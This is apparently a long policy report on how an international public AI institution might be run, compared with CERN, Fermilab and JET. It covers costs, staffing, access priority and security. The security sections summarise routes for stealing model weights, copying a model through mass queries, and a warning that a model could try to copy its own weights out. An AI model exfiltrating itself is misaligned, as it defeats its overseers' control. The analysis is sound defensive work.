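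The user facility therefore looks cheap partly because companies pay to develop the models it studies. If the companies stopped sharing those models, governments would have to compel them to share, train their own models at the cost worked out above, or accept that public researchers would work on older ones.

### Renting out chips and selling licences

An institution could earn some of its money back. Juijn and colleagues argue that if the European laboratory failed, it could recover most of its investment in equipment by renting the chips to companies and academics. It might find customers, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to users other than the frontier companies. But the would-be operators of Europe's gigafactories doubt that enough companies want to rent.

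Rental income would probably fall far short of the cost, even with plenty of customers. Without staff, the European budget is €27 billion, and 400,000 GPUs run for about 10.5 billion GPU-hours in three years. If customers rented 80% of those hours from the first day, they would have to pay about €3.20 per GPU-hour to cover the cost. But the institution would start renting only after its own research had failed. If that took two years, and rental prices fell as fast as compute per euro improved, an hour would by then sell for about €1.70. Renting out the whole machine for the third year, again with 80% of hours sold, would bring in about €4.8 billion, or 15% of the €31.5 billion.

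This estimate is pessimistic in some ways, because the buildings would keep much of their value and rental prices could hold up for years in a chip shortage. But an institution that relied on renting out its compute would have less left for the research it was set up to do.

CSCS is a small test of how much outside work can contribute to a facility's costs. In 2025 it received 13.3 million francs for work outside its main user programme, including public contributions for international projects, and spent 17.6 million on that work. Outside work therefore didn't subsidise the main programme that year, although 6.2 million of the spending was investment that may bring returns later.

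CERN earns little from licences. In 2025 it signed 89 knowledge-transfer agreements and earned 4 million Swiss francs from them, 0.3% of its revenue. A good AI model would earn more than accelerator technology, and Juijn and colleagues expect companies to pay for versions adapted to European users. But customers will pay only for a model that is better than the free ones, so the institution would have to be close to the frontier before it could earn the money to stay there. It would also have to keep the weights private to sell access, which would limit what it could share with outside researchers.

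## Who employs the researchers and who gets priority

A user facility gets most of its researchers without hiring them. Users keep their jobs and pensions at their home institutions and visit for as long as the experiment needs them. CERN had 7,494 users in 2006 and 11,821 in 2016, and the number has since passed 12,600. Its staff has stayed at a little over 2,500 since 2016. Users can also come from countries that aren't members. In 2016, institutes in the United States, which isn't a member, sent 1,927 users, more than institutes in any member state did.

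An in-house laboratory has to persuade each researcher to change employer, and often country, but it then gets their full attention, which users can rarely give. *The relationship between CERN and its visitors in the 1970s* (Krige 1990) quotes a physics lecturer at Manchester University who expected to have to divide his time about equally between his university and a distant laboratory, often day by day. He was married, and saw no way to continue in this kind of research once the accelerator at Daresbury, in north-west England, had closed. Physicists who asked for less teaching risked annoying their departments, and those who didn't ask played a marginal part in their own experiments.

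Users of a computing cluster mostly avoid this problem because they can send their jobs from home. They would face it if security rules made them work on site.

A user facility can't fix a shortage of researchers at its users' home institutions. If companies hire the best AI researchers away from universities, the facility loses them as users too. The facility could admit company employees, as INCITE does, while their companies keep paying them. This may be the cheapest way for a public institution to get a frontier engineer's time, but the company would choose whom to send and would probably expect something in return.

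### A hundred applicants for each post

CERN advertised 213 staff vacancies in 2025 and had 21,255 applicants, about 100 for each post. In 2019 it had 124 vacancies and 14,046 applicants, about 113 for each. It increased its number of vacancies by 72% in six years without running short of candidates.

This is only weak evidence that an AI institution could recruit as easily. Many of the 21,255 were presumably unqualified, and some of the vacancies must have been for technicians and administrators. People who design particle accelerators also have few other places to work, whereas people who can train large language models can choose among rich companies.

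About 35% of CERN's staff are on limited-duration contracts, a share that has stayed between 33% and 35% since 2019. If fellows and graduates are included, more than half of CERN's own people will have to leave or win a permanent post. Fixed terms bring in new people and send experienced ones back to universities. In an AI laboratory, fixed terms carry a particular risk, because staff can learn how to train a frontier model in three or four years and a company can then hire them.

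### What could replace company pay

According to Krige, CERN in the 1970s set its salaries mainly by comparison with other international organisations and with industry, partly on the argument that it was essentially a service organisation and so should follow engineers' pay scales. CERN now spends an average of 214,000 francs a year on each staff member. Staff of international organisations usually pay no national income tax on their salaries, so their pay is worth more than it looks.

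AI companies pay far more. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee, more than five times what CERN spends per staff member. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, claimed on a podcast that Meta, a rival, had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief replied that offers of that size were for only a few senior people.

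Juijn and colleagues budget €500,000 a year for each employee of their proposed European institution, which is generous for a public body but well below OpenAI's average. The institution could still afford some top researchers. Paying 100 people €10 million each would cost €1 billion a year, which is two thirds of the planned staff budget but only about a tenth of the institution's total spending.

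Such high salaries would be harder to defend politically than to fund. When CERN revised its salary scales in December 1974, physicists in the member states protested that the laboratory was becoming an oasis of high pay. Partly in response, CERN's management gave staff a 2% rise at the end of 1975, divided unevenly among the grades, instead of an 8.1% cost-of-living rise. Governments that objected to physicists' pay at CERN would be unlikely to accept paying a public employee €10 million.

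A public institution would therefore have to offer something else. Compute is the easiest thing to offer academics. Dividing the European machine's 400,000 GPUs among 2,000 researchers would give each one 200, more than most university groups have in total. This would appeal more to professors than to OpenAI engineers, and it would appeal less to both each year as the chips aged.

**Publication rights** should also appeal to people at the companies, which publish little. A researcher who wants to return to a university needs papers. But an institution that keeps its models closed would also have to restrict what its staff write about them. The closed in-house laboratory would therefore lose much of this advantage, even though it competes most directly with the companies for staff.

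**Mission** is harder to weigh. It clearly helps CERN, but CERN has no richer rival trying to hire its particle physicists with a mission of its own. Several AI companies pay well and also present their work as the responsible way to develop a dangerous technology. Apertus is better evidence, because its 17 core members worked for universities and built a respectable model. Some capable people will evidently accept academic pay for work they believe in. It is unknown whether there are enough of them to build a frontier model, which the Apertus team did not try to do.

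**Job security** might also attract staff. CERN argued in the 1970s that it couldn't recruit and keep good staff without permanent posts, because employers in its member states offered them. Permanent posts may still attract engineers with families, but probably not people who expect to earn enough in five years to retire.

People with different employers who share a machine have to agree on who uses it first. Particle physics and fusion projects have a long record of handling this badly.

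### Berkeley and the "truly national laboratory"

In the early 1960s the largest American accelerators were at Berkeley in California and Brookhaven on Long Island. According to the CERN Courier, regional boards managed the two laboratories. Physicists from nearby universities directed the research and had the best access, while physicists elsewhere had to ask for time on the accelerators.

Leon Lederman, an experimental physicist at Columbia University, argued against this arrangement in a June 1963 paper, "The Truly National Laboratory". *In Leon's company, it seemed that anything might be possible* (Quigg, 2020) recounts that Lederman accused the in-house groups at both laboratories of taking all the best beam time and leaving scraps for visitors. He wanted the next laboratory to put visitors first but keep an in-house group, which would maintain the accelerator and could take part in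 experiments.

Berkeley expected to build the next big accelerator, and in 1963 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) funded its preliminary design. A government advisory panel agreed that Berkeley should build it but wanted a corporation with members from across the country to run it. Edwin McMillan, Berkeley's director, objected that such a group would waste time reaching agreement and that visitors would get fair access without it. Westfall's *The Site Contest for Fermilab* (1989) describes what followed. In January 1965, 25 university presidents met to discuss how to manage the laboratory, and the meeting led to a new association of universities that would build and operate it. The AEC then held a national contest for the site and received 126 proposals from 46 states. On 16 December 1966 it chose Weston, Illinois, a village of 380 people near Chicago.

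Berkeley therefore lost a machine that its physicists had spent more than two years designing. Lederman's complaint was one of several causes. Midwestern physicists had recently failed to get an accelerator of their own, and politicians from the region were demanding a share of research money. Many people also suspected that President Johnson had made a deal with an Illinois senator. But the complaint had given other universities a reason to insist on a national laboratory rather than a second Berkeley machine.

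The site committee found that money and ingenuity could overcome most physical drawbacks of a site, and gave "paramount importance" to whether a site would attract permanent staff and visiting physicists. Attracting staff would matter even more for an international AI institution, which could put its chips wherever electricity is cheap but would need offices where engineers want to live.

### How a users' paradise worked

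Robert Wilson, the first director of the Illinois laboratory now called Fermilab, set out to build what he called a "User's Paradise". *Building Fermilab*, by Wilson and Kolb, describes how he tried to prevent strong in-house groups from taking over. He first estimated that Fermilab's own physicists should do about a quarter of the experimental work. From 1968, users had their own organisation, which reported to the universities' association and not to the director. A committee of nine outside physicists advised on which experiments to accept. Each of three regions sent three members: a specialist in electronic detectors, a specialist in bubble chambers (tanks of liquid in which particles leave visible tracks) and a theorist.

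The rules worked better than the buildings. The roof of the first experimental hall leaked continuously, and groundwater ran through the underground pits where some teams worked, which at first had no toilets. Wilson had designed them this way to save money, and he admits some users stopped speaking to him.

Wilson and the users also disagreed about the accelerator. It reached its design energy of 200 GeV in March 1972, and many users wanted steady beams at once because they had students to train and grants to justify. Other users' experiments required the highest energies, and Wilson took their side. The machine reached 400 GeV in December. Wilson made this decision himself, and no allocation committee could have settled it, because it was about what kind of machine to run. At an AI institution, the director might have to decide whether to give outsiders a stable model for a year or replace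 it with a better one every three months.

Users also did some of the host's work. When many of the accelerator's magnets failed, Fermilab moved its physicists from work on the experimental halls to repairing the magnets. A team from the California Institute of Technology then did much of the work of bringing beams to the first hall, and completed its experiment by 1974. In 1977, Lederman and his colleagues discovered particles at Fermilab that revealed a fifth type of quark. He accepted the post of director in 1978 and held it for ten years.

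### CERN and its visitors

CERN's staff and visiting researchers quarrelled more after the arrangement between them became fairer. In 1961, five of the six teams doing electronic experiments at CERN's main accelerator consisted only of CERN employees, apart from the occasional individual visitor. This was true of three of 12 teams in 1965 and three of 22 in 1969, when nine others consisted entirely of visitors. In 1973 there were no teams made up only of CERN employees. Yet Krige finds that visitors' complaints grew in the early 1970s.

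His main explanation is that visitors were losing their alternatives. CERN's share of European spending on high-energy physics rose from 30% in 1966 to 46% in 1972. In February 1971 the member states agreed to build a much larger accelerator at Geneva, the SPS, which would make most national machines obsolete. Britain closed its two in 1977 and 1978. Electronic detectors also needed adjustment during a run, so physicists using them had to spend months at CERN, whereas those using bubble chambers could take their photographs home. Visitors can put up with poor treatment at a laboratory if they have a working accelerator at home, but they want a say in running the laboratory if they depend on it.

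In 1973 a committee of European physicists set up a working group to examine the complaints. Krige groups the complaints under five headings and traces each one to a 1987 review of CERN.

| Complaint | CERN's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| CERN kept the large equipment projects for itself | It had the engineers, and shared equipment needed neutral control | No longer a complaint in 1987, since the new detectors needed outside institutes |
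| Too many staff had permanent posts | Long projects need continuity, and good people expect security | The permanent share rose from about 60% to 91% by 1987 |
| CERN officials filled the committees | The people who run the machines need to be there | Stricter rotation of members from 1976, and more say over computing |
| CERN's own groups got better support | Home institutions should equip their own teams | Some charges ended in 1976 and a users' committee began in 1978, but complaints were back by 1987 |
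| Staff earned far more than visitors | Different employers use different pay scales | Still a complaint in 1987 |

Visitors wanted CERN to have fewer permanent posts so that more people could spend time there, but management moved toward more permanent posts for 15 years. The share on limited-duration contracts is now 35%, close to the 40% that visitors thought too low in the early 1970s.

Outsiders chaired all the CERN committees that dealt with experiments on particular machines. In October 1973, the SPS committee had nine visitors, four ordinary CERN members and ten CERN officials who sat on it because of their jobs. When the working group looked into the complaints, it found that most visitors were fairly satisfied with this. But the committees rejected few proposals, partly because three senior CERN physicists had already talked to the applicants, and many ideas went no further than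 those conversations. Outsiders therefore sat on the committees that made decisions official but had much less influence on the earlier conversations that shaped them. The same could happen at a computing centre if a friendly engineer informally tells applicants that their project won't fit the machine.

Visitors also objected to how CERN chose its computers. The group that advised on large computers had 14 members, nearly all of them CERN staff. The new central computer delivered in 1972 had software that handled large amounts of data on magnetic tape badly until at least the end of 1973. In 1976 CERN replaced the group with a committee of four CERN members, four outsiders and a secretary. Home institutions were supposed to provide most of the visitors' computing, but the extra time visiting teams needed at CERN came to 38% of the experimental division's computer use in 1974.

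Differences in funding and pay caused resentment among people who did the same work. CERN's own groups had a research budget of about 50,000 francs per physicist a year and half a technician each. Visitors had to pay for some workshop services in Swiss francs, which were getting more expensive, while a charge to a CERN group only moved money between internal accounts. A second working group reported in 1976 that physicists in the member states earned between a quarter and half as much as CERN staff in equivalent jobs. Even with Geneva living allowances, visitors earned less than their CERN colleagues.

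Krige concludes that these were conflicts over ownership and control, and that they will last as long as the laboratory does. Visitors believed that CERN belonged to all of Europe's physicists. The staff accepted a duty to serve them but regarded the laboratory as their own, since they ran it and would take the blame if it failed. His evidence supports this conclusion for the period he studied, though he relies heavily on a working group set up because people had complained. The 1987 review also found uniform praise for CERN's experimental facilities. Such friction seems normal in a shared laboratory that people badly want to use.

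### JET: unequal pay and a change of design

The Joint European Torus (JET), at Culham in Oxfordshire, was Europe's largest fusion experiment. From when it began operating in 1983 until the end of 1999, a European joint undertaking ran it with its own project team, so JET was closer to the in-house design than CERN's experiments were.

The team's members had different employers. The UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), which hosted the project, lent its employees to JET, while staff from other countries could get temporary posts as European civil servants, with better pay and conditions. Some of the British staff went to court. In *Ainsworth v Commission and Council* (1987), the European Court of Justice ruled that only it, not national courts, could hear such claims. In 1996 Europe's Court of First Instance held that JET needed an objective reason to restrict the movement of UKAEA staff more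 than that of other researchers (judgment published on BAILII, a free archive of case law).

Further claims came from people who had worked at JET without the status of European employees. Stephen Sanders and 94 others brought one case (Official Journal of the European Union, 2007), and the Court of First Instance (2004) decided another, brought by Richard Eagle and 12 others, on 5 October 2004. On 12 July 2007 the court ordered the European Commission to pay almost £30 million to more than 100 people, according to Monckton Chambers' *£30m Damages against the Commission* (2007). Monckton's barristers acted for the claimants, so its account favours them, but the award isn't in dispute. Split equally among all 108 claimants, it would be a little under £280,000 each. The claimants had spent seven years on the case.

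By then JET had changed how it was organised. When the joint undertaking ended, UKAEA began operating the machine, and from 2000 onwards teams from fusion laboratories across Europe planned and ran the experiments. The visiting researchers stayed on their home institutions' payrolls, while UKAEA staff kept the machine working. JET spent about 17 years under its own project team and then 24 as something like a user facility, until it closed at the end of 2023.

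JET's results don't show which arrangement was better. The project team set JET's record for fusion power, 16 megawatts, in 1997. The visiting teams set its records for total fusion energy, 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023, against about 22 in 1997. But they also had a new inner wall, more heating power and two more decades of research to draw on. JET still did world-class experiments after the change, which is useful to know for an institution that starts with its own team and might later want to admit visiting ones.

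An AI institution could easily repeat the mistake over pay. It would probably have permanent staff, people on loan from national laboratories and contractors from technology companies, all debugging the same training run. It could reduce the trouble by deciding at the start who counts as an employee, but some staff would still know that the contractors working beside them earned several times as much.

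### When a service facility loses its experts

Complaints from visitors push a laboratory to give its own researchers less time on the machine. If it cuts their time too much, they end up only maintaining the machine for others, and the people who could improve it have no reason to stay. The equipment is then worse than it would have been, even though visitors have fair access to it.

Wilson was trying to build a paradise for users, but he saw that visitors would need good Fermilab physicists to set up the experimental halls and help with the experiments, and that good physicists wouldn't come just to serve other people. So he promised each of them up to half their time for research of their own choice. Wilson and Kolb admit that many never got it in the rush to build, and that nobody kept records. The only arrangement was an unwritten understanding that a year of work on the facilities earned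 a year of research of their own.

Fermilab also shows how much one expert can contribute. In existing accelerators, the equipment that extracted the protons and sent them to the experiments was only about 60% efficient, and the lost protons made the surroundings radioactive. Alfred Maschke, an accelerator specialist who had come from Brookhaven, invented a method that he said would extract at least 99%. Specialists elsewhere didn't believe him, but he was right, and Wilson thought the invention must have saved millions of dollars. Maschke left in 1971 after a serious disagreement with Wilson.

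Europhysics News (1974) accepted CERN's insistence on having its own experts and design offices for equipment that industry didn't normally make, because engineers almost always modify such equipment once it is in service, and running and maintaining it takes expert staff. The same is true of a large AI cluster. CSCS's engineers found faults in Alps because they worked on the Apertus run for months, and they would have learned much less from watching other people's jobs in a queue.

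Synchrotron light sources, accelerators that produce intense X-rays for visiting scientists, reserve a minority of their beam time for staff. The ESRF in Grenoble, for example, has an in-house research programme beside its much larger user programme. Its scientists look after the beamlines, the stations where visitors do their experiments. They also use the beamlines for their own research, which gives them a strong reason to keep the equipment working well.

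How much of an AI machine's capacity the staff should get depends on what they need it for. If they need it only to keep their skills sharp, a small share is enough. Each of the Apertus team's early tests used a model with 1.5 billion weights and would have taken roughly 900 GPU-hours at the speed of the final run. Five per cent of Alps's yearly capacity is 4.7 million GPU-hours, enough for about 5,000 such tests.

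Building models in-house takes far more compute. Wilson planned to give his own physicists a quarter of the experimental work. A quarter of Alps is about 23 million GPU-hours a year, but a model like Apertus would need 27 to 62 million if experiments took up the same share of the total as they do at the companies. Staff who built one such model a year would need 29% to 66% of a machine the size of Alps. At the upper end, outside users would be left with about a third of the compute, which would put them in the same position as Lederman in 1963.

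## Keeping model weights and research secrets safe

Any visitor or employee with access to an AI institution's machines could take secrets out. The institution has three kinds of secret to protect, and they leak in different ways.

**Weights** matter most to a thief who wants a working model. But they take up a lot of space, which helps the defender, as RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect them, points out. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Suppose the host lets only one megabyte a second leave the machines that hold them. A thief who used the whole allowance would need:

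2 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 10⁶ bytes per second = 2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 23 days

Storing the weights less precisely could cut that to about a week, which still gives the host some time to notice. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful, and others ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

People can carry **training methods** out in their heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND report, cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a rival whose methods are t months behind needs 2^(t/8) times as much compute, or eight times as much for a two-year gap. Some of the most valuable methods are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. But a stolen method helps only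 a thief who has the chips and engineers to use it.

**Dangerous findings** are results that could help somebody do harm, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards or an inexpensive way to give an open model a hazardous ability. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that small teams could use inexpensive methods of this kind to strengthen models that anyone can download. So a facility that hosts only open models, with no weights worth stealing, can still have findings it needs to keep secret.

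### Six ways out

| Route | User-facility design | In-house design |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | Many, on computers the host doesn't manage | Few, unless the laboratory opens its models |
| Visiting staff | Short stays, and little contact with the host's own methods | Long loans from member states, with full view of the methods |
| Home-institution computers | Hold users' code, results and any weights they downloaded | A risk mainly when staff or partners work remotely |
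| Publication | Users need papers and decide what goes in them | Management can review papers first |
| Insiders | Host engineers who can reach many teams' files | Model builders who know the methods, and some who can reach the weights |
| Outside intruders | Can pick the weakest of many sites | Have fewer sites to attack but more to gain |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including stolen passwords, bribery, planted job applicants and armed break-ins. One of them, taking an extra copy that is less well protected, is a particular problem for a user facility that gives out weights, because its security then also depends on the security of each user's home institution. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which somebody irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time, citing press reports about Meta's first Llama model and a Mistral model. Both leaks probably came from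 people who had received a copy legitimately, since Meta had offered the Llama weights to approved researchers and Mistral had shared its model with early customers.

Query access doesn't release the weights, but users can still copy much of what a model can do, as MiniMax did with Claude. MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would fit into 87 of the batches that Argonne allows, though nobody needs to copy models this way at Argonne because most of its models are open. RAND recommends limiting the number of queries from each account, but a limit low enough to stop this kind of copying would also hinder large safety tests.

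Training methods mostly leak through people. The experts consulted for the 2026 report worried most about human intelligence, which includes bribery, planted employees and ordinary conversation. They also thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords or former employees. The risk is greater for an in-house laboratory, where hundreds of people may know how the model works. A facility that only provides compute has few methods of its own to lose, but a company that brings a secret training technique there has to trust the host's engineers and the barriers between its files and other users' files.

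Dangerous findings get out mainly through publication, and the person who leaks them may think they are doing a public service. User facilities such as INCITE generally expect openness. A host could require users to show it sensitive papers before publication, but it would have to write that into the user agreement and find people able to judge the papers. An in-house laboratory can review papers more easily because it employs the researchers, though review won't stop a former employee from talking.

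### RAND's five levels

RAND sorts attackers by the money and people behind an operation, then defines a security level (SL) for each kind.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Approximate size of the operation | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Not specified |
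| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | 2 |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | 8 |

SL2 includes keeping weights on servers rather than laptops. SL3 restricts who can access the weights and requires those people to use software that makes the weights hard to copy. At SL4, hardware limits how fast data can leave. SL5 requires a completely isolated network for storing weights, and even approved staff can't carry large amounts of data out of the room.

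The levels come from interviews with about 30 experts and a review of known attacks, so they are informed judgements. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined state. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet possible. A first draft of an SL5 standard for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

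The leading companies are well short of that level. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, judges their security to be broadly equivalent to SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on the site AI Lab Watch, was more critical. It guessed that OpenAI was slightly above SL2 and noted that Google DeepMind claimed only SL2. It also objected that Anthropic's standard left out insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. That is a large gap, because SL3 is supposed to stop insiders.

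These are outsiders' estimates, and the companies have reasons not to publish details. SL2 to SL3 seems a fair estimate, though some companies have a few stronger measures. The 2026 commentary also lists recent failures, including one in April 2026 when an unauthorised group reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access given to a contractor. Using a model is much less serious than copying its weights, but a user facility would give many more people this kind of access.

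A public institution doesn't need the same level of security for everything it holds. Open models need only the ordinary precautions of a computing centre. But if a company lends a closed model, the facility becomes another place it could be stolen from. The company could reasonably demand security at least as good as its own, or keep the model on its own machines and let the institution's users connect to it.

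### Letting users in without letting the weights out

Experts interviewed by RAND disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. The 17 core members of the Apertus team would just about fit within that limit, but the 3,000 employees of the proposed European institution would not, and neither would a user community like CERN's.

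RAND would ease the conflict between access and security by letting people use a model without holding a copy of it. Thousands of users could send queries while only a few engineers could reach the weights.

Internal access is harder to provide safely because it produces a lot of data. The largest Llama 3.1 model produces 16,384 activations per token in each of its 126 layers. At two bytes each, that is about 4 megabytes per token, or 4 gigabytes for a 1,000-token prompt. Recording all the activations for 200 such prompts would produce about as much data as the model's 405 billion weights. A host that limits outgoing data tightly enough to protect the weights can't let users download all the activations from their prompts.

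The host could run the analysis on its own machines and send back only a small result, such as a graph. But it would then have to run users' code next to the weights, and under RAND's SL3 benchmark such code should be minimal and allow only simple forms of access. NDIF's lists of operations may offer a compromise, because the host could check each list against the operations it permits. Some unusual experiments would fail the check and need slow manual review, but most people could still do most of their work.

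These measures protect weights much better than findings, because a user who discovers a dangerous prompt can write it down on paper even if the interface is perfectly secure.

### Fewer people, a better target

An in-house laboratory has fewer people to vet than a user facility. The European proposal's 3,000 staff would be about a quarter of CERN's 12,639 users, and they would work at a few sites under one employer. The laboratory could screen them when they join, issue their computers and watch for unusual copying.

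But the laboratory would also hold unreleased models. The most capable attackers RAND considers may spend up to $1 billion on one operation. A state that spent that much to steal a model from a €31.5 billion laboratory would still get it cheaply. A safety laboratory would also hold versions of its models that lack safeguards or were deliberately trained to misbehave. The 2026 commentary argues that companies should protect such internal models more heavily than the models they sell, and the same reasoning applies to a public laboratory. It also warns that a model with access to company systems could try to copy its own weights out.

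Protecting the laboratory's methods would be harder on its staff than protecting the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the work into compartments, so that no insider can learn everything. To protect against leading state agencies (level 4), they add publication reviews and strict rules on foreign travel, and allow remote work only from approved places. At level 5 they propose banning remote work on protected methods, restricting travel further and providing living quarters on site. They admit that compartments are awkward in AI research, because people often need to combine ideas from different parts of a project.

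In a multinational laboratory, the member states would argue about which staff should have access to which compartments. RAND lists planted employees as one attack route, and the governments best able to plant them might be members. Each member could ask to vet the others' staff or to keep its own people in charge of the weights, but the laboratory could grant the second request to only one member.

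RAND also warns that an organisation will find it much harder to protect its weights if the host country's intelligence service has a history of operating against domestic targets. It expects that reaching SL5 would require help from the national security community. An international institution has no intelligence service of its own, so it would have to rely on a member's. That member would learn a great deal about the laboratory's defences, and other members might not consider the arrangement any safer.

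### How CERN ended its work with Russian institutes

CERN shows how an international laboratory can lose a large group of users for political reasons. Its 2017 annual report listed 1,033 users from Russian institutes out of 12,236, according to CERN's *A Worldwide Lab*. That was 8% of users, more than from any country except the United States, Italy and Germany.

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, and CERN suspended Russia's observer status on 8 March, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024). In December 2023, the CERN Council, which represents the member states, decided to let the cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus expire (CERN, 2023). The Belarusian agreement ended in June 2024 and the Russian one on 30 November 2024, almost 33 months after the suspension.

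CERN's decision was based on scientists' institutes, not their nationality. The Council's resolution, reproduced in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, explicitly exempted Russian scientists affiliated with institutes elsewhere. A Russian physicist at a German university could therefore continue working with CERN, but one at a Moscow institute could not.

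The number of users from Russian institutes had already fallen. A CERN spokesperson told Chemistry World in 2024 that fewer than 500 remained and that most didn't live near the laboratory. The day before the cut-off, The Swiss Times' *Cern ends cooperation with institutes from Russia and Belarus* (2024) put the number below 350.

CERN's (2025) user map for 31 December 2024 has no entry for Russia or Belarus, but it lists 305 users from the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR). JINR is an intergovernmental laboratory at Dubna, near Moscow, and CERN kept its agreement with it. The 2017 list has no separate entry for JINR, so its users were probably among the 1,033. If so, about 30% of that number still had access through JINR.

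Users from the countries and JINR on the 2024 map total 12,406, slightly more than in 2017. Users from institutes in China had grown from 266 to 472. CERN as a whole therefore replaced the people it lost, though individual experiments may have lost skills that were hard to replace. According to CERN, Russian computing centres had also supported all four large LHC experiments.

When CERN cut off access to an accelerator, most of what the departing physicists had learned there was already public. An AI institution that lent compute could close accounts in the same way, but it couldn't take back copies of the weights it had given users, and a departing member's staff would keep whatever training methods they had learned. It would also need to end access to a secret model faster than the 33 months CERN took.

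### Foreign nationals at American laboratories

The United States does restrict access to some nuclear sites by citizenship. The Department of Energy's current order, *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (31 March 2026), bars citizens and agents of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia), weapons production plants and sites that support naval nuclear propulsion. They can enter areas open to the public, but need a waiver certified to Congress to enter any other part of these sites.

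Congress had considered a ban covering all 17 of the department's laboratories. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), more than 8,000 citizens of China and Russia got access to the laboratories in fiscal year 2023, out of about 40,000 foreign users. The department objected that a proposed ban would have a "significant impact" on its laboratories. AIP later reported that the final law left out the broader version and covered only the sensitive sites.

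At the open laboratories, the same order slows access but does not bar it. People from the countries of greatest concern need a background check before they start, and the department advises sites to request it at least 45 days ahead. Jefferson Lab (2025), which runs a particle accelerator in Virginia, told its users that vetting would take longer for citizens of China, Russia, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. For the most sensitive technologies, a request from a Chinese, Russian or Belarusian citizen normally needs approval from a senior official in Washington. Researchers under a user agreement at the department's scientific user facilities are exempt from that extra review, though not from the background check.

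The department therefore applies looser rules to user facilities than to other laboratory work, even for the same person. Frontier and Aurora, the INCITE machines, are at open laboratories, so a Chinese citizen could in principle still use them after vetting.

The laboratories also restrict what their foreign staff can do. Only US citizens can approve access requests. At Berkeley Lab, an open laboratory in California, employees from the "countries of risk" can't host visitors from any country on the department's sensitive list. A national laboratory can impose these rules because one government owns it, but an international one would have to decide whose list to use.

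US lawmakers continue to press for tighter rules. In January 2026, eleven senators asked for a ban on Chinese citizens at all the national laboratories, according to New Kerala's *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs* (2026). They cited the AI race and argued that vetting can't solve the problem because Chinese law can force citizens to help the intelligence services. The U.S. House of Representatives' *GATE Act of 2025* (2026), a bill whose text is dated July 2026, would bar certain foreign nationals, including Chinese and Russian citizens, from the national laboratories. The defence bill for fiscal 2026 also restricts International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors from the four countries, according to The Washington Times (2025). The host of an AI institution in the United States might refuse to admit some of the institution's staff.

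### Whether security defeats the purpose

Governments would create an international institution partly so that scientists from different countries could work together. If it adopted the strictest security rules, it would lose many of those scientists. Excluding Chinese and Russian citizens would have removed at least a fifth of the American laboratories' foreign users in 2023. The remaining researchers would have to accept limits on travel, publishing and remote work, for less than a company pays.

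The usual response is tiered access, and the American rules already work roughly this way. Anyone could use the open models. Vetted users could query closed models or study their internals on the host's machines, and a few engineers could access the weights. Juijn and colleagues propose a two-tier version for Europe.

Access tiers protect training methods less well than weights. An interface can let people use a model without giving them its weights, but people who build a model together have to share their methods. For this reason, RAND's 2026 report predicts that security will conflict with productivity more for methods than for weights. An in-house laboratory at the frontier would therefore have a large restricted tier containing most of its model builders, whereas a user facility could keep its restricted tier small.

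Governments would also care about who is admitted to the top tier. If admission were based on nationality, some member governments would be paying for a model that their own citizens could not work on. If it were based on individual vetting, members would have to trust each other's checks. A government that accepted neither arrangement would probably join only the open tier, which requires little of it, and keep its best researchers at home.

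## Who can refuse or stop a dangerous experiment

Suppose a team wants to find out whether extra training would let an open model break into computer networks without human help. The question is reasonable because software companies could prepare if they knew the answer early. But if the training works, the team will have made a model that can attack networks. Vetting people and guarding weights does little to prevent this, since the people running the experiment have authorized access. Somebody has to decide whether the experiment should happen, and somebody has to be able to stop it partway through.

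### The project at a user facility

The team's own university can refuse the experiment first, through an ethics board or by declining to sign the user agreement. Reviewers then judge the proposal's scientific merit and the efficiency of its code. Neither criterion covers whether the result could hurt anyone, so a host that wants a safety review has to add one.

The host can also ban whole subjects in its conditions of use. INCITE's centres exclude work on developing nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, but that doesn't clearly cover a study of hacking, and the host relies on applicants to describe their work honestly. EuroHPC decides on applications to its fast Playground route within two working days, which is too short to debate whether a cyberattack study is worth the risk.

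Once the job starts, the host depends on what its operators can see, which is the account that started it, how many chips it uses and for how long, how much power they draw, and how much data moves between them or leaves the building. The chip-hours give an upper limit on the FLOP. The traffic is a decent clue to the kind of work, because chips that train one model together exchange updates at every step and save a large checkpoint at regular intervals. An operator could probably tell a long training run from a climate simulation, although a user could disguise the training run, which would slow it somewhat.

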